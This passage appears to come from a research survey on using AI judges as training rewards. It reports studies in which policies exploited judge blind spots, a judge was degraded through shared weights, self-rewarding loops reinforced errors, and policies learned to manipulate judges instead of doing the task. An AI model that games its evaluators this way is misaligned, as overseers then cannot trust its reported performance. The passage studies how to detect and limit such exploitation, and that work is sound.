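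*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence on the current policy's answers. The earlier work it cites calibrated judges of reasoning steps only once, for a single policy. Such adjustments need enough fresh labels to detect a change in the judge's bias. If people and the judge disagree on 20% of pairs, a team with 500 human labels for each of two policies could reliably detect only a shift in bias of more than about 5.5 points. Many of the improvements a team wants to measure are smaller than that.

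## Whether AI judges drift as the policy changes

An AI judge can label each answer as soon as the policy writes it, so AI labels need never fall behind the policy as human labels do. But if the judge's standards are wrong for the answers the policy now writes, more AI labels will repeat the error. This can happen in three ways:

- The policy learns to write answers that a fixed judge wrongly scores too high.
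- The judge and the policy share weights, so training the policy also changes the judge.
- The judge has the same weaknesses as the policy, or as other judges meant to check it, because the models have similar origins.

### Blind spots in a fixed judge

Like a reward model, a fixed AI judge can become stale. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on grade-school mathematics problems. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. The policy's reward increased with how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right.

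Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems at the start:

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
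| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The judges only partly explain the policy's failure to improve, since it also made no clear progress when the reward was true correctness. But its accuracy held steady in that case. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points when rewarded for true correctness and showed no detectable gain with any judge.

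The wrong solutions that passed looked much like correct ones. One set out every step correctly but gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Larger Qwen2.5 judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, but the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters differed widely, so size alone does not reliably predict how often a judge will accept wrong solutions. Wang recorded how far the policy had moved when a judge began to accept 30% of the wrong solutions it would originally have rejected. This happened at 5.0 to 7.3 nats for a 3-billion-parameter judge with the smaller policy, and at 13.5 to 15.8 nats for a 7-billion-parameter judge with the larger policy. A KL limit measured with one AI judge may therefore be much too high for another.

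An AI system can exploit a judge without any change to the system's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote an AI agent's instructions. The optimizer found keywords that the judge favored and added instructions to include them in explanations. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

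### When the judge and the policy share weights

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied image generators that can also assess whether an image matches a prompt. They trained one, Scale-RAE, to raise its own score. The judge used the model's original, frozen weights in one version and the weights being trained in another.

A panel of three models trained on human preferences about images served as an outside check. With both versions of the judge, the model's own score rose while the panel's score fell. On GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, the model lost 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked good but no longer quite matched their prompts. For example, a white truck had become a van in one image.

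To test whether training had damaged the judge, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one image that matched the prompt and one that didn't. The frozen judge scored the matching image higher 81% of the time throughout, while the shared judge's accuracy fell from 81% to 63%. The training method did not directly reward the model for making its judge more lenient, so the judge got worse only as a side effect of sharing weights.

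Freezing the judge prevents this damage, but the judge becomes stale. Chen and Pan measured how similarly the frozen judge and the panel ranked the current policy's images, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over 2,000 training steps. By then the policy had moved about 12 nats of KL, though KL figures for images and text may not be comparable.

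### Retraining a judge on its own labels

Chen and Pan tried to correct the drift by updating the judge on the policy's latest images, using the judge's own labels, over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Agreement with the panel recovered after each update and then fell again, and the recoveries got weaker. Agreement peaked at 0.50 after the first update but at only 0.19 after the fourth, about the same as for a judge that had gone 2,000 steps without an update.

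The loss function for comparisons helps explain why a judge's own labels can't correct it. Suppose the judge gives answer 1 a probability q of winning, while people would choose it with probability p. Each label moves the difference between the two scores in proportion to the label (1 if answer 1 wins, 0 if it loses) minus q. The average push is:

- Human labels: p − q
- Labels drawn at random from the judge's own probabilities: q − q = 0
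- Labels that always name the judge's favorite, when that is answer 1: 1 − q

If q is 0.7 and p is 0.4, human labels push the score difference down by 0.3, towards the right value. Randomly drawn self-labels have no effect on average. Labels that always name the judge's favorite push the difference up by 0.3, which makes the judge more confident in a mistaken preference. Chen and Pan's judge scores single images instead of pairs, but its labels also contain no new information about what people want. The brief recoveries may have come from the judge adapting to the kind of image the policy was now producing.

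Self-rewarding training applies the same loop to language models. A model writes answers, scores them and trains on the scores, often for several rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. If each round maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty with β = 1, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones. The first answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, even if it is the worse answer.

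This process can look like learning when the model's most likely answer is usually right. Wang observed a similar effect in the first 50 steps of training against a separate judge. The larger policy's accuracy on randomly sampled solutions rose 23 points, but its accuracy when it always chose the most likely next token barely changed. The policy had mostly become more consistent, which a team that tests only sampled answers could mistake for a new ability.

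An AI judge can reward more wrong answers when the model is usually wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of mathematics answers, with reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The final gap of 74 points was close to the maximum of 80, which would mean that every wrong answer passed.

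### External scores for one image in sixteen

In Chen and Pan's remedy, the judge changes along with the policy for the first 250 steps, then stays fixed. After that, the external panel scores a small number of the images, and its scores replace the judge's.

In the full method, the judge also scores each image with several amounts of noise added, which makes its score harder to exploit. A controller compares the locked judge with a copy that is still changing, and sends the panel the images whose scores have risen most in the changing copy. The method then uses the panel's scores on these images to adjust the scores of other images in the same group.

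| Source of the reward | GenEval score | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 0.495 | – |
| Locked judge only | 0.449 | 2.51 |
| Panel scores every image | 0.515 | 7.43 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter judge scores every image | 0.560 | 10.38 |
| Locked judge, panel scores 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 2.64 |
| Full method, panel scores about 1 in 16 | 0.602 | 2.91 |

Even the simple version, with one image in sixteen scored externally, did better than having the panel score every image. It did not beat the separate 7-billion-parameter judge, which checked whether images matched their prompts. The full method beat both, so its advantage came from the extra scores and the choice of images as well as from outside evidence. The ranking was the same on a second image generator, Show-o2.

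More panel scores eventually made the results worse. In the simple version, GenEval fell from 0.544 with one image in sixteen scored by the panel to 0.531 with one in four, and to 0.515 when the panel scored everything. The panel's score was much higher in the last case, so the policy had probably begun to exploit the panel too. Part of the gap may also arise because the panel considers how images look, which GenEval doesn't measure. A KL penalty didn't replace outside scores, since none of the strengths Chen and Pan tried allowed as much learning as the simple version while keeping the panel's score from falling.

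The panel consisted of fixed models, so these experiments don't show what live raters would have added. Chen and Pan also ran a small blind study in which three people compared images for 100 prompts. When the raters had a preference, they said the original model's images matched the prompt better than those from frozen-judge training 68% of the time, and better than those from shared-judge training 74% of the time, so the decline was visible to people. The panel agreed with the majority of raters on 76% of the pairs, but on only 67% when both images came from trained models. A panel like this can also lose accuracy as policies improve, and then it needs human labels of its own.

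Outside evidence also kept a scoring model accurate in a study of text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge trained to write critiques of two answers before choosing one, and a second model that scored the critiques. When the second model stayed fixed, it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. It remained accurate when the researchers updated it at every step, using comparisons between the judge's latest critiques and human-written ones.

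The human critiques came from an existing dataset. A written critique can serve as a reference for any number of new critiques of the same two answers, so detailed human feedback may go out of date more slowly than simple labels. But the answers stayed the same while the critiques changed, so the experiment doesn't show that old critiques would help with a new policy's answers.

### Errors that judges have in common

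A team might instead use several AI judges and hope that some catch what others miss. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ gives the same result:

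equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, any number of these judges is worth fewer than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 4.8 here. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Judges from different developers are a better choice than copies of one model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more similar errors when they share a developer or architecture. But more accurate models also make more similar errors, so upgrading all the judges may make them less independent.

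Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with a model built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. Some of these may not have been real errors, since human raters also disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

These studies compared judges on ordinary answers. Training makes the errors that judges share more dangerous because the policy learns to exploit them. The wrong answers that Zhou's models learned to write also passed judges from other model families. A strict ensemble of judges from three families still accepted 55% of these answers, and training directly against the ensemble did not solve the problem.

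Earlier work cited by Chen and Pan found that AI judges can also favor their own writing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Much of the judge's self-preference may therefore cancel out when both answers come from the same policy.

The bias matters more when the answers come from different models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.5 points for the judge's own style turns an even match into a 62% win rate, so a policy that drifts towards that style would appear to be improving. But a judge from the same model family as the policy isn't always easy to exploit. In Wang's experiment, the policy was a Qwen2.5 model, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted fewer of the policy's wrong solutions than any other judge did.

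### Judges that reason before scoring

All of Wang's judges answered without reasoning first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reasoning helps a judge stay reliable when policies are trained against it. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

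The policies exploited every judge that scored directly, at sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. With reasoning judges of only 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising.

This difference was hard to predict from tests on a fixed set of answers. On a measure of agreement with the gold judge where 100 is perfect, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8 and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge 89.3. Judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning before scoring were easier to exploit than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 produced the policies that the gold judge rated highest.

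The rising gold scores were misleading. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to manipulate the judge instead of doing the task. One policy did this in every one of the more than 100 answers they checked. That policy's strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to a standard model's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions did not stop the manipulation.

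The gold judge may have missed the exploitation because it shared the reasoning judges' errors. Those judges had learned to imitate its reasoning and may have learned its errors as well. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning. Policies exploited these judges too, but the gold judge gave those policies low scores. This fits the explanation, although these judges were also slightly less accurate to begin with.

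Other evidence suggests that reasoning first makes a judge more accurate. Wahi rewrote the scoring instructions for an AI judge of code quality over four rounds without improving the judge. Telling it to give its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, Wahi did not train a policy in that test, and in the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, direct-answer judges usually produced better policies. A reasoning judge may let a team train for longer on some tasks, but the team still needs a way to tell when the judge has failed.

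### What independent human labels add

Human labels can provide a check on AI judges because people's mistakes have a different origin. An answer that exploits a weakness common to several language models may look absurd to a person. Liu and colleagues discovered manipulation by reading answers that two strong AI judges had rewarded. Wen and colleagues showed that training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. But if people and AI judges make different mistakes, each can reveal some of the other's.

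The labels used to check a judge must be separate from those used to improve it. One version of Wahi's code-quality judge exactly matched 80% of the scores on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. The drop is mainly a warning about overfitting, since no policy had changed. It also only partly reflects agreement with people, because engineers scored just the first 15 directories and a model tuned on their scores labeled the rest.

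A team also needs people to check answers on which its AI judges agree, because reviewing only the disputed cases misses errors that all the judges share. If 5% of the answers that every judge approved are bad, a random sample of 300 should contain about 15 bad ones. If people find none in the sample, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all such answers are bad. An exploit that appears in nearly every answer, like the one Liu and colleagues found, would be obvious within the first ten answers reviewed.

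These answers have to come from the current policy. Chen and Pan's frozen judge lost most of its agreement with the panel within one training run, so a statistical correction based on the starting policy's answers would have been out of date by the end. Beam's developers collected new human ratings every two weeks, but a fast training run can change a policy substantially in much less time. A team can instead schedule human checks by how much the policy has changed, and add one whenever the AI judge's scores rise unusually quickly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned to manipulate the judge.
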